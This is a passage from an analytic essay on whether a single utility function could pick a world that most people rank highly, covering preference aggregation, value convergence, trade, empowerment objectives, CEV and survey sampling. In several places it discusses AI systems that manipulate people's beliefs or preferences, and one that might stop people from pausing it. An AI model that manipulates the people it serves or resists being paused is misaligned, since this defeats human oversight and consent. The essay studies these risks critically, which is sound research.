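All four prefer *x* to *y*. A random world from *x* gives each of the two people at least 80 per cent of their best utility. In the other case, two of the three worlds give the commenter 10 per cent or less. The class a world belongs to accounts for 98 per cent of the variance in the first person's utilities, but only 28 per cent of the variance in the commenter's. The convergence hypothesis therefore requires both that everyone prefers the same class and that the differences within that class are small compared with the difference between it and everything else.

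Partial agreement can be enough to meet the rank criterion. Suppose everyone prefers every world in a class to every world outside it, and the class makes up a share *s* of the reference set. Then every world in the class is in everyone's top *s*. A utility function that gives the highest value to all worlds in the class and a lower one to the rest would meet the criterion even if the quota were everyone, although people disagree about the order within the class. This would be a remarkable result if the class were one per cent of a sensible reference set.

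But the result means little unless the class is small, and people agree more easily on large classes. In the model, *x* is half of the worlds, so in general the result guarantees only that its worlds are in everyone's top half. It also isn't enough for people to prefer the class on average. Someone with utilities of 100, 0 and 0 for *a*, *b* and *c*, and 30 for each of the other worlds, prefers *x* to *y* on average but ranks *b* and *c* last.

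### What people agree on today

People with very different outlooks agree on some abstract goals. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay in the same series as *No Easy Eutopia*, notes that they widely value health, wealth and autonomy. Some moral disputes also stem from disagreements about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences.

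The essay also cites the World Values Survey, according to which values tend to shift from traditional to secular and rational, and from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression, as societies industrialise and then move to a knowledge-based economy. But whether values are converging overall is disputed. The essay's bibliography includes a 2024 paper by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, *Worldwide divergence of values*.

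Even if values have been converging, Forethought doubts that this will continue. The trend towards liberal values may have been an accident of which countries industrialised first and won the major wars. It may depend on economic conditions that advanced AI would end, or on pressure to fit in with trading partners. Such pressure can change beliefs as well as behaviour. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government to end polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

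People agree less about concrete choices than about abstract goals. In the experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, the average majority margins imply that about 17 per cent of people were in the minority on a typical kidney allocation, and about 30 per cent on a typical trolley problem. These choices were between two options with a short list of features, whereas whole worlds differ in far more ways.

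### Same priorities, opposite rankings

People can have identical priorities and still rank worlds differently. Suppose Mina and Tom both care most about health, then freedom, then wealth, and judge a world by a weighted sum of its scores on the three:

| | Mina's weight | Tom's weight | World X | World Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.50 | 0.40 | 8 | 5 |
| Freedom | 0.30 | 0.35 | 2 | 6 |
| Wealth | 0.20 | 0.25 | 5 | 5 |

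Mina gives world X a score of 5.6 and world Y a score of 5.3, while Tom gives X 5.15 and Y 5.35. They would rank the three goods identically in a survey, but they disagree about which world is better.

If the three goods vary independently and by the same amount across the reference set, Mina's and Tom's scores have a correlation of 0.98. Both welcome any change that improves one good without harming another. But suppose a powerful optimiser has already made all such improvements, leaving only the worlds on a straight line between X and Y. Each step along the line makes things worse for Mina and better for Tom, so they rank these worlds in exactly opposite orders.

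Forethought similarly argues that people who agree now may disagree as technology advances. Someone who wants pleasant experiences and someone who wants to satisfy their preferences both support good health because it helps them both. With enough technology, the first might want a state of undifferentiated bliss, which could leave few meaningful preferences for the second to value. The essay compares this to people who start from the same place and walk in slightly different directions. They are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

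Greater wealth might make people's preferences more alike if they turned to altruism once they had satisfied their own needs. The essay's figures for billionaires show little of this so far. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. People could also spend extra money on selfish projects with no obvious limit, such as owning more galaxies than a rival. The figures are weak evidence about everyone else, but they count against the idea that abundance alone would make people want the same things.

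### How narrow the target could be

Moorhouse and MacAskill use an example they call "common-sense utopia" to test the idea of a future that nearly everyone would like. In it, a hundred billion people live at any one time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There is no war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. This is close to what Ruthenis has in mind, and many people would presumably put it near the top of their rankings.

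The two philosophers nevertheless list many ways in which it might fall far short of the best possible future. Anyone who thinks more happy lives make the world better could object that it is billions of times too small. Others may care how its inhabitants treat digital minds, which could be owned like software or outvote biological humans. Some environmentalists would consider settling other star systems a catastrophe, while people who value flourishing lives over barren rock would consider leaving them empty a terrible waste. The inhabitants could all be content, so they might not notice any of these flaws.

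Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if very few likely futures achieve half of the best feasible value, and "easygoing" if many do. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy, for different reasons:

- If value grows in proportion to resources, a mostly-great future needs almost all the resources within reach, and has to put them to nearly the best use.
- If there is a limit on the value of the whole universe, human actions make such a small difference to the total that value is still roughly proportional to resources.
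- If there is a limit on the value that humanity can add, and good and bad things count separately, then a tiny proportion of bad things can spoil the result.
- If that limit applies after subtracting bad things from good ones, many futures can be mostly great.

The third case is surprising but follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a future's value is its good score minus its bad score, and each score can be at most 1. If a common-sense utopia around one star already has a good score of 0.5, and bad things are scored the same way, then an equal amount of bad has a bad score of 0.5. A civilisation that filled the reachable universe with good things, except for one star system's worth of bad, would therefore have a value of at most 0.5.

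The fourth case is the easygoing one, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible because it implies that a future with a million galaxies of good things and a million galaxies of equally weighty bad things is worth no more than extinction. It also implies that adding a common-sense utopia around one star would make that future mostly great.

Their argument is about moral views, and most people's preferences may be much more easygoing. It also concerns a future's share of the best feasible value, which is a poor guide to how that future ranks. A common-sense utopia could be worth a tiny fraction of the best feasible future and still be better than nearly all other feasible futures. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one contributor makes the related point that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value need not be barren or hollow. Our own world,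 even without all its harm and pain, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that modeling value as a product of factors between 0 and 1 leaves out futures worse than extinction. If such futures are common, mediocre worlds will rank higher because there are more terrible ones below them, so the rank criterion becomes easier to meet without the chosen world being any better.

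### Trade instead of agreement

People don't have to want the same things to get most of what they want. Ruthenis pointed out that his critic's example included only worlds given entirely to one side. The flatworm could keep a cubic mile around it unchanged while the commenter got the rest of the universe. He thought people might similarly each get a safe garden of their own and have to accept only that everyone else's gardens exist.

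Forethought describes a larger version of this, in which one group would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and another wants as many happy lives as possible. If the first group gets our galaxy and the second gets the other 20 billion or so reachable galaxies, both can have almost everything they want. Such a division could meet the rank criterion even if the two groups shared no abstract goal.

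People with different values can sometimes share the same resources. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, both might accept a society whose members are blissful and wise. Similar views can be harder to reconcile than very different ones. Two people who care about worship but believe in different gods may find it harder to compromise with each other than with an environmentalist.

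Trade works worst between groups that always want more resources and have different ideas about how to use them. If *k* such groups have equal shares, and none values what the others do with theirs, each gets only 1/*k* of its best outcome. At most two groups can each get half of their best outcome. If the groups also object to how the others use their shares, as the pizza-lover objects to seafood, each gets even less.

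A commenter on Ruthenis's post proposed avoiding such conflicts by giving every mind its own simulated paradise. Others replied that many people would hate to live in a fake reality, even if they never found out. If the shared variable were "happiness", it would not capture this objection, since a real paradise and a convincing imitation could score the same. The dispute suggests that a single variable has to include more than people's experiences to represent what they want.

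Forethought considers trade a more realistic route to a near-best future than moral convergence, but points out several obstacles. One group could threaten to create things another group hates, such as suffering animals, unless it gets more resources. Even if few of these threats were carried out, they could destroy most of the future's value according to views that weigh bad things heavily. A majority could ban something that a minority values highly. If only a few people held power, many views might have nobody to bargain for them. *Stratified Utopia* discusses a bargain under which people who want mechanical bodies might have to leave Earth. One reader commented that they doubted a war over moral values would lead to such a good compromise.

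A single-minded optimiser could create the divided world without anyone having to trade, but somebody would still have to decide how much each group gets, which brings back the problem of choosing weights and zero points. The timing of a bargain also matters. According to Forethought, some people might get most of what they want from a bargain struck today, because they still have ordinary needs that are cheap to meet. Once they were very rich, only their insatiable wishes would be left to bargain over.

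### Empowerment as the shared variable

Empowerment, one of Ruthenis's candidates for the shared variable, means giving everyone more resources for whatever they care about. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) turns a similar idea into an objective for an AI system. The system estimates how many different goals each person could achieve, without trying to find out what anyone wants. To make this estimate, it uses a model of how people behave when they have a given goal.

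A goal *g* is a set of states that a person might want to bring about, and *V(g)* is the probability that they would succeed if they tried. The effective number of goals open to person *i* is

*Xᵢ = Σ V(g)^ζ*,

and their power is *log₂ Xᵢ*, measured in bits. The exponent *ζ* is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes then has an *X* of 2, or one bit of power. Someone who can reach each of four outcomes with a probability of one half has an *X* of 4 × ¼ = 1, or no bits.

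To combine people's power, the simplest version of the objective makes the following sum as small as possible at any given moment:

*1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + … + 1/Xₙ*.

This strongly favours people with little power. If one person has eight goals open to them and another has two, the sum is 0.625. If both have four, it falls to 0.5. But if one of them drops from four goals to two, the sum can't return to 0.5 however much power the other gains. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) makes this protection an explicit axiom, requiring that some losses to one person be too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to outweigh. Since probabilities can't exceed 1, nobody becomes a utility monster just by wanting something very intensely.

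The full objective also covers future power, and the system only softly maximises it, so it tends to choose better actions without always choosing the best. Heitzig and Potham expect this to make the system follow instructions, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. The design also encourages the system to make commitments. In the model, people expect the worst action the system hasn't ruled out, so the system can increase their estimated power by, for example, labelling its buttons and promising to respond to them in a certain way.

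But the number of goals depends on how finely we divide them. Suppose someone can put each of ten pebbles on either side of a path. There are 1,024 possible arrangements, so if each counts as a goal, the person has ten bits of power. Someone who can freely choose among ten towns, ten careers and ten partners has 1,000 combinations, and therefore slightly less power. Heitzig and Potham hope to obtain suitable goals from what language models have learned about the things people generally want. This might exclude the pebble arrangements, but it would bring back part of the problem they hoped to avoid, because somebody would have to check that the list of goals represents what matters to people.

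Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge that their system might manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes prevent people from pausing it, and that errors in its model of the world could lead it to make mistakes. They haven't tested it with real people. A better model might fix some of these problems. People may not rank worlds by how much power they have, which is a harder problem for the convergence hypothesis. Someone who can choose freely between four dull lives has two bits of power, and someone guaranteed their favourite life with no alternatives has zero, but many people would prefer the favourite life.

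Most people want at least some power because it helps them get other things, so it is a good example of the instrumental goods that Forethought discusses. The essay compares someone who loves owning books with someone who wants to be well-read. The collector will end up with far more books, including many she never reads. Similarly, a machine that maximised people's options as an end in itself could keep adding and preserving options long after most people would rather have used them.

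## Whose preferences count, and after how much reflection?

So far, we have assumed a fixed list of people, each with one ranking of worlds. But Ruthenis's phrase "most humans' preferences" doesn't specify whether future people count, whether a sadist's wishes matter as much as anyone else's, or whether to go by what people want today or what they would want after years of thought.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the design of any machine that follows society's views into three decisions: standing (whose values to include), measurement (how to identify those values) and aggregation (how to combine them). Different decisions can lead to very different behaviour, so Baum denies that society has a single aggregate view for a machine to discover. In the rank criterion, standing determines the list of people, measurement determines their rankings, and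 the quota and depth determine how to combine those rankings.

### Who has standing

One of Baum's examples is a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its passengers. They may like to go fast, but the extra energy use harms everybody else, and those people have no say in how the car drives. He cites a study in which the car's programming changed its energy efficiency by 13 per cent.

Even counting the preferences of "everyone alive today" raises the question of whether to include children. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and elections normally exclude children. Baum thinks excluding them may not matter much as long as their parents' views count, because parents invest heavily in their children's success. Future generations' interests are more likely to be neglected, since people tend to care less about distant events.

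But future people could also outnumber the living. Suppose we include the eight billion people alive now and 100 billion who will live later. The living then make up 7.4 per cent of the total, so a world that all of them rank last could still meet a 90 per cent quota. Separate quotas for the two groups would prevent this.

The rank criterion needs one list of people for all worlds, but different worlds would contain different future people. Separate quotas would not solve this problem. If the list were whoever lives in the world we are testing, an optimiser could meet the quota by filling that world with people who like it.

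Baum also mentions animals, ecosystems and AI systems as candidates for standing. A chimpanzee can't rank whole worlds, so if it had standing, somebody else would have to rank them on its behalf.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggests starting with the humans alive today and having the machine use their combined, better-informed wishes to decide whether chimpanzees should have a say. Baum argues that designers would still have to decide whose preferences count. A group can vote on who belongs to it, but the result depends on who belonged at the start. In the United States, for example, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

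Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers' starting point could make a huge difference. He prefers to start with a collective process because it could later decide to leave individuals to their own wishes, whereas a process that started with separate individuals could never change the rules for how they affect one another.

### Sadists, and people who mind what strangers eat

Under a 90 per cent quota, up to a tenth of people can dislike the chosen world, so a few sadists can't block it and nobody has to identify them. But the quota treats sadists and victims alike, so if nine tenths of people enjoyed the suffering of the rest, a world that made the rest suffer could pass. Adding up utilities has a similar problem, because the sadists' enjoyment counts in full and could outweigh the harm to their victims.

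Many people have preferences about how strangers should live. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) gives the example of beliefs about other people's sexuality, and warns that automatically counting such preferences could restrict those people's freedom.

In 1970 Amartya Sen showed that preferences of this kind can create a conflict between individual freedom and unanimous agreement. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people who could read it, a prude and a libertine:

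| World | Prude's ranking | Libertine's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the book | First | Last |
| Only the prude reads it | Second | First |
| Only the libertine reads it | Last | Second |

The prude would rather suffer through the book than let the libertine enjoy it. The libertine would like to read it, but would prefer that the prude read it.

In Sen's liberal paradox, a prude and a libertine may each decide whether to read a book if the other doesn't. The prude would choose not to read it, so society should rank "nobody reads it" above "only the prude reads it". The libertine would choose to read it, so society should rank "only the libertine reads it" above "nobody reads it". A transitive ranking must then put "only the libertine reads it" above "only the prude reads it", but both people prefer the reverse. No utility function can respect both people's choices and their shared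 preference, because the three rankings form a cycle.

The rank criterion favours agreement. If the three worlds have equal weight and the quota requires both people, only the world in which the prude reads the book passes at a depth of one third. The prude then has to read it unwillingly, while the other person, who wants to read it, can't. That might be acceptable if the two had freely made a deal, but an optimiser could impose it without asking them.

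### Leaving some preferences out

In the 1970s, John Harsanyi proposed excluding antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice from the social total. He thought that concern for other people's wishes rests on goodwill towards them, and that goodwill can't require us to help one person hurt another. Ronald Dworkin objected to counting a wider class, which he called external preferences: preferences about what other people should have or do, rather than about what one has or does oneself. He argued that counting these preferences amounts to counting some people more than once, because how well a person fares then depends partly on what others think of them.

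Without external preferences, the prude cares only about not reading the book and the libertine only about reading it. The world where only the libertine reads it is then best for both, and it passes at a depth of zero. Likewise, in the food example, neither person minds what the other eats any more, so neither can do better than free choice.

However, both the prude and the libertine originally preferred the prude to read the book, so excluding external preferences overrules something they agreed on. This is a problem for Ruthenis, who hoped for a target that was correct by humanity's own values, whatever a designer thought of them. Deciding that malice doesn't count is a moral judgement, even if nearly everyone shares it.

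The exclusions are also hard to define. Excluding all external preferences would discard a parent's wish for a child to be happy and a stranger's wish that nobody should starve. Harsanyi's narrower rule keeps these but requires judging people's motives, since someone who wants a murderer to suffer may be moved by justice, malice or both. Excluding antisocial people altogether would be even cruder. Baum notes that a designer would have to define who they are, and that ideas about madness and mental illness have changed greatly over time.

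Some people might want their own external preferences excluded. Ruthenis imagines a pizza-lover who refuses to let such a petty preference influence the future of humanity. This refusal is a meta-preference, a preference about how one's own values should be used or revised. If most people felt this way about their external preferences, leaving these preferences out would follow from their own wishes. That argument would not justify excluding the preferences of a sadist who is happy to be one.

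### Protecting people outside the quota

With eight billion people and a quota of 90 per cent, 800 million people can rank the chosen world last. When people compete for something, such a result can even make the quota easier to meet. In the earlier example of self-interested people dividing a cake, giving a tenth of them nothing can meet a quota of 90 per cent at a smaller depth than giving everyone an equal slice. With a quota of 51 per cent, almost half can get nothing, while the others rank the division in about their top 14 per cent.

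Requiring unanimity would prevent this, but it would give everyone a veto. No world can be in the top half for two people with opposite rankings, so a few people who want everybody dead could rule out every world the rest of us would love.

A milder remedy is to keep the quota and add a floor, so that everyone has to rank the world above some much lower level. For a large population and a quota of 90 per cent, this is how a floor affects the cake:

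| Everyone must rank the division in their top | Smallest slice, compared with the average | The favoured 90 per cent rank it in their top |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no floor) | 0% | 32.9% |
| 90% | 10.5% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 69.3% | 35.6% |
| 36.8% | 100% | 36.8% |

A low floor takes very little from the majority here and still gives everyone about a tenth of an average slice. But a floor for one person again limits how highly someone with the opposite ranking can rate the world. If the world has to be in the top 90 per cent for a person who wants everybody dead, it can't be in the top tenth for anyone with the reverse ranking. Floors on utility, like those of Wojtowicz and colleagues, also depend on what each person happens to want.

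Rights avoid this difficulty because they protect particular interests however people rank worlds. Gabriel describes them as claims by individuals against groups, which limit what anyone may do for the sake of the total, and Dworkin called them "trumps". We could apply the rank criterion only to worlds in which nobody tortures anyone or leaves them to starve. People who want everybody dead would then have the same protection as everyone else, but they would have no veto.

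Somebody would have to write the list of rights, though. Gabriel thinks rights against harm have wide support but give little guidance about which goals to pursue. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. He also warns that it may be difficult to guarantee that a machine that learns mainly by maximising something will respect rights. The liberal paradox applies here too, since a right to choose one's own reading can rule out a world that everybody prefers.

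### What people would want if they knew more

Present preferences can be a poor guide even when harmless. Gabriel quotes Sen's observation that people who have had hard lives and little hope may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than others. Such people might be content with a world that offers them far less than they would want if they had known a better life.

Yudkowsky proposed using what people would want if they had better knowledge and judgement. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not his volition, which is to have the box with the diamond. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to everyone. It is what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people we wish to be, and had matured together, as far as our wishes would then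 agree.

In another example, Fred wants to kill Steve. He gives a public-spirited reason, but his real motive is hatred, which he thinks never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, the idea would horrify him. Fred's extrapolated volition therefore excludes the murder without anyone overruling him on moral grounds, but only because he already disapproves of hatred. Gabriel notes that, according to David Hume, people can be fully informed and reason well about how to achieve their aims and still want to harm others.

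CEV would take into account how strong and clear preferences are, as well as how many people share them, so a weak, confused preference of 60 per cent of people could lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. It would also require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, Yudkowsky thinks this would be a reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake, but not to fill our lives with it. Before finishing the essay, he had second thoughts about building such rules in from the start, because they could make it too hard for people to agree on better ones.

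Ruthenis suggests that CEV might produce the utility function he is looking for, but the two proposals have different aims. His function would lead an optimiser to a world near the top of most people's rankings. Yudkowsky expects CEV to give humanity emergency help and perhaps set a few background rules, without optimising the details of people's lives. If people wanted something else, CEV would replace itself or shut down. If their extrapolated wishes were too chaotic to yield an answer, it should fail visibly and safely instead of guessing.

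CEV doesn't guarantee protection for minorities either. Yudkowsky considers a case where, after extrapolation, only 20 per cent of people would care about being nice to others. The other 80 per cent might take away the minority's say, or allow anyone with enough computing power to create conscious beings and torture them. He admits his design doesn't rule this out, but he refuses to add a bill of rights because he thinks the programmers would then be taking over the world. He also expects that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. The most he would allow is a "Last Judge", who could look at the outcome and accept or reject it.

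Longer reflection may also lead to a world that present people would hate. Yudkowsky thinks some horror is inevitable, just as Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by much of American life in 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. We could require that people rank a world highly both before and after reflection. If 90 per cent rank it highly now and 90 per cent would after reflection, at least 80 per cent would rank it highly both times. But people's present prejudices could then rule out worlds they would later be glad to live in.

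### Armstrong's programme for one person

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong set out a research programme that stays much closer to people as they are. He wants to turn one person's preferences, at roughly one moment, into a utility function. Combining different people's functions is a separate question.

Armstrong starts with partial preferences, which compare situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor. He looks for them in people's mental models of the world because you can't tell what someone wants from behaviour alone. Someone who loses at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. Armstrong and a colleague had shown that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem.

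His procedure has roughly four steps:

1. Find out what the person would prefer in response to short hypothetical questions, and how strongly. The questions must not put them in an unusual state of mind or lead them through a long argument.
2. Group similar preferences and extend each group to a comparison of all possible worlds. A fear of mugging might become a general preference against violence and theft.
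3. Put these preferences on a common scale and add them up, with more weight for stronger ones and less for those about extreme situations.
4. Use the person's meta-preferences to raise or lower the weights.

Suppose someone gives wealth a weight of 3 and honesty a weight of 2. A world that scores 1 on wealth and 0 on honesty then gets a total of 3, while a world with the opposite scores gets 2. If the person's wish to be less greedy halves the weight of wealth, the first total falls to 1.5 and the honest world ranks higher. For preferences about what kind of person to be, Armstrong considers replacing the sum with a smoothed version of the minimum, so that gains elsewhere can't easily make up for losing an important part of one's identity.

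The procedure corrects mistaken beliefs but not bad character. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they wrongly expect it to make them happy, the utility function will value their happiness and not the relationship. But a bigot's utility function will be bigoted unless the bigot has strong meta-preferences against it. Armstrong suggests removing people's preferences for harming others before combining their functions, so he still faces Harsanyi's problem of deciding which preferences to exclude.

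Armstrong accepts that many choices in the procedure are arbitrary. He is looking for an adequate function and hopes that different versions would all avoid disaster. A machine could only approximate the function, but he argues that this may be enough. For example, a machine could prevent some pain by ending all human contact, but most people would obviously hate this, and a very intelligent machine should be able to predict that. Armstrong therefore expects that the best world according to the approximation would rank highly according to the exact function, even if the two functions were very different by other measures.

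This is the rank criterion for a population of one. The argument is plausible for failures that people would recognise, but a powerful optimiser might find worlds whose flaws are hard to see. Like any imperfect proxy, the approximation could be accurate for most worlds and still badly overrate the one the optimiser chose.

### Meta-preferences and the order of experiences

Ruthenis worries that we could learn a person's values only by simulating their mind. The same worry applies to Armstrong's procedure, because we might have to follow someone's whole process of reflection to find out which shortcuts their meta-preferences would allow.

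Even a perfect simulation might not give a single answer. Suppose Ana wants to adopt whatever values she finds most convincing, and she is about to read two books, one in favour of a life of contemplation and one in favour of a life of public service. Whichever she reads first will convince her so thoroughly that the other will seem shallow. She will rank a world of monasteries in her top one per cent if she starts with the book on contemplation, but in her bottom half if she starts with the one on public service. Ruthenis thinks that reflection could have many such endpoints, vastly different but equally legitimate.

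We could count Ana as supporting a world only if she would rank it highly after having her experiences in most of the possible orders. Fewer worlds would pass, but the result would depend less on who chose her reading list. Yudkowsky similarly wants CEV to leave options open where people's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable. Armstrong's short questions avoid much of the problem because they give people little opportunity to change their minds. For the same reason, his utility function can leave out what Ana would learn from reading both books.

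### When the optimiser can change people's preferences

Another difficulty, according to Armstrong, is that people dislike being told what they want. If a machine announced someone's true preferences, that person might well disagree whatever it said. Armstrong suggested involving people in constructing their own utility functions, and added that if the function seemed safe enough, we might want the machine to subtly manipulate people's preferences towards it. A commenter objected that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the machine less and rebel more.

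Manipulation would also make the rank criterion circular if we judged a world by the preferences its inhabitants have once they live in it. An optimiser could make everyone love whatever world it had created. Every inhabitant's *tᵢ* would then be zero, and the world would pass at any quota and any depth.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally models this problem. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions, a single reward function evaluates every step. The paper replaces that function with a family of reward functions, *R_θ(s, a, s′)*, where *s* is the present state, *a* is the machine's action, *s′* is the next state and *θ* represents the person's current preferences. Different values of *θ* can give the same step different rewards, and the machine's actions can change *θ*.

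Some invented ratings show why it is hard to choose which preferences to use. Suppose a machine can get someone to spend a year on one of three activities:

| Activity | Rating by her present preferences | Rating by her preferences a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | 5 | 5 |
| Learning the piano | 2 | 9 |
| Playing an addictive game | 1 | 10 |

Her present preferences favour television, and judging each activity by the preferences it would produce favours the game. Many people would think the piano is the best choice, but neither method selects it. If we add the two ratings, the piano and the game tie at 11.

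*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight natural definitions of alignment for cases where people's preferences change and a machine can influence them. Each definition either can fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical. The paper also shows that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward a machine for influencing people in questionable ways.

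For the rank criterion, the safest choice is to use the preferences people have before the optimiser acts. The optimiser then can't win approval by changing what people want, but it may hold them to wishes they would have outgrown. We could also accept changes that people's present meta-preferences endorse. But if people could legitimately end up with many different values, the optimiser could still steer them towards whichever ones were easiest to satisfy.

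People could exploit the same weakness. Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* discusses how people might deliberately change the values that an AI system follows. They could also try to change who makes up society, through fertility policy or genocide. Fixing the list of people in advance would remove the incentive to change who makes up society, but it would exclude anyone born later.

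### Fair principles instead of true ones

All these decisions involve moral judgements. Gabriel argues that we should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than try to find the correct moral theory first. He thinks it very unlikely that any existing theory captures the whole truth. Even if one did, its supporters probably couldn't convince everyone else through evidence and reason, so building it into powerful AI would impose it on people who had reasonable grounds to disagree.

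We could start with values that different moral views already share. For example, people can support human rights because they believe life is sacred or because they think rights reduce harm. But people may use the same words to mean different things. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found convergence on principles such as fairness and privacy but substantial disagreement about what they meant. Private companies had produced the largest share of the documents, and several regions, including Africa and Central Asia, were underrepresented.

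Gabriel also considers John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. He expects them to want safe AI, opportunities for human control, and perhaps a rule that AI must bring the greatest benefit to the worst off. The cake example supports his view that they would care about the worst off. The average slice is the same however the whole cake is divided, so people who didn't know which slice they would get, and disliked risk even slightly, would choose equal slices over a division that left a tenth of them with nothing.

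Another option is to let people discuss and vote on the principles. This could give the result a legitimacy that a philosopher's argument lacks, because people would actually have endorsed it. But somebody would first have to decide who could vote, and whether voters should be individuals or states.

Yudkowsky similarly asks what he would advise terrorists to do if they were about to build a superintelligence and wanted to avoid mistakes. They would not accept his values, but they might accept advice to include everyone and to allow for their own errors. He concludes that he should follow the same advice.

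Fair principles still rest on moral premises, such as Gabriel's assumption that people are free and equal, which some moral traditions deny. Like the negotiated standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour, his principles don't give every world a number, but they could help people choose the quota, the floor and the list of those who count. Gabriel also wants the procedure to cope with widespread moral error, because past societies accepted serious injustices and ours may be doing the same. An optimiser with a fixed utility function built only from today's rankings could make such errors permanent.

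## How could anyone check a candidate function before maximising it?

Somebody would have to find a candidate function's errors before a machine maximised it. One test, based on the rank criterion, is to work out the function's best world, describe it to a random sample of people, and count how many rank it highly. But the sample may be unrepresentative, the people in it may misjudge a world they know only from a description, and the machine may not bring about the world they approved.

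### How many people to ask

Suppose 1,000 people, picked at random from all of humanity, tell us whether they rank a certain world highly. Let *p̂* be the share who say yes, and *p* the share of all humanity who would. By Hoeffding's inequality,

*P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)*,

where *n* is the number of respondents. For 1,000 respondents, the right-hand side is 5 per cent when *ε* is about 0.043. We can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the two shares are within 4.3 percentage points of each other. To conclude that the world meets a quota of 90 per cent, we would want at least 94.3 per cent of the respondents to support it.

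This works only if we choose the world before asking. If we ask the same people about a million worlds and pick the most popular, its support in the sample will tend to be higher than its true support, because of the optimiser's curse. For a margin that holds for all million worlds at once, we must make the chance of error for each world a million times smaller, which raises the margin to 9.4 points.

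A cheaper solution is to choose the world with one sample and check it with another, which brings the margin back to 4.3 points. If the world fails the check, we can try a different one with new respondents, but the margin has to increase to allow for repeated attempts. For up to 20 attempts, it is 5.8 points.

Each person's verdict is also hard to get. If someone prefers the world to 298 others drawn at random from the reference set, we can be 95 per cent confident that they rank it in their top one per cent. But someone who prefers exactly half a per cent of the reference set to this world would pass the test only 22 per cent of the time, so the test would miss many real supporters.

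A sample can also miss small groups. If a world is dreadful for eight million of the eight billion people alive, there is a 37 per cent chance that the 1,000 respondents include none of them. This matters little for a quota but a great deal for some aggregates. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) derives sampling margins for several ways of combining utilities, including the average and the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product). If utilities range from 1 to 100, its formulas put the sample average of 1,000 people within about 4 points of the true one, but the geometric mean only within about 25. The margin for the geometric mean grows without limit as the lowest possible utility approaches zero. A sample is almost useless for estimating the minimum, because there may be only one person as badly off as the worst-off, and that person is almost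 certainly not in the sample.

### Sampling questions as well as people

Nobody could answer every question about a world, so a survey has to sample questions as well as people. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies a procedure whose only input is a list of pairs, each consisting of a question and one person's answer to it. More important questions are more likely to be on the list. The procedure then picks one of several candidates, each of which answers every question. When developers train a language model, for example, the pairs are people's comparisons of two responses, and the candidates are the behaviours that training could produce.

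If all the questions have yes-or-no answers, the procedure can pick the candidate that agrees with the most answers in the sample. Qiu proves that with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every candidate's agreement with the sample is within *ε* of its agreement with the population, provided the number of pairs is at least

*(c/ε²) · V · (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))*.

Here *c* is a constant and *V* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of questions on which the candidates give every possible combination of answers. *V* is 10 if there are ten questions and a candidate for each of the 1,024 combinations, but only 1 if there are just two candidates that disagree on every question. The chosen candidate's agreement with the population is then at most 2*ε* below the best candidate's.

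The required sample therefore grows with the flexibility of the candidates. Qiu compares this to an election in which politicians tailor their messages in fine detail, so voters have to watch more debates to find out who really agrees with them. Likewise, by Hoeffding's inequality, keeping the margin at 5 points for every world that *k* yes-or-no facts can describe takes about 139 respondents per fact. The 44 billion facts in the earlier example of random rankings would require six trillion people.

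Qiu's guarantee concerns average agreement, so a candidate that meets it could be seriously wrong on a single question. It could agree with people on 99 per cent of questions, weighted by importance, and still be wrong about whether anyone may be tortured. A maximiser could then make that one error outweigh everything else, as with any imperfect proxy.

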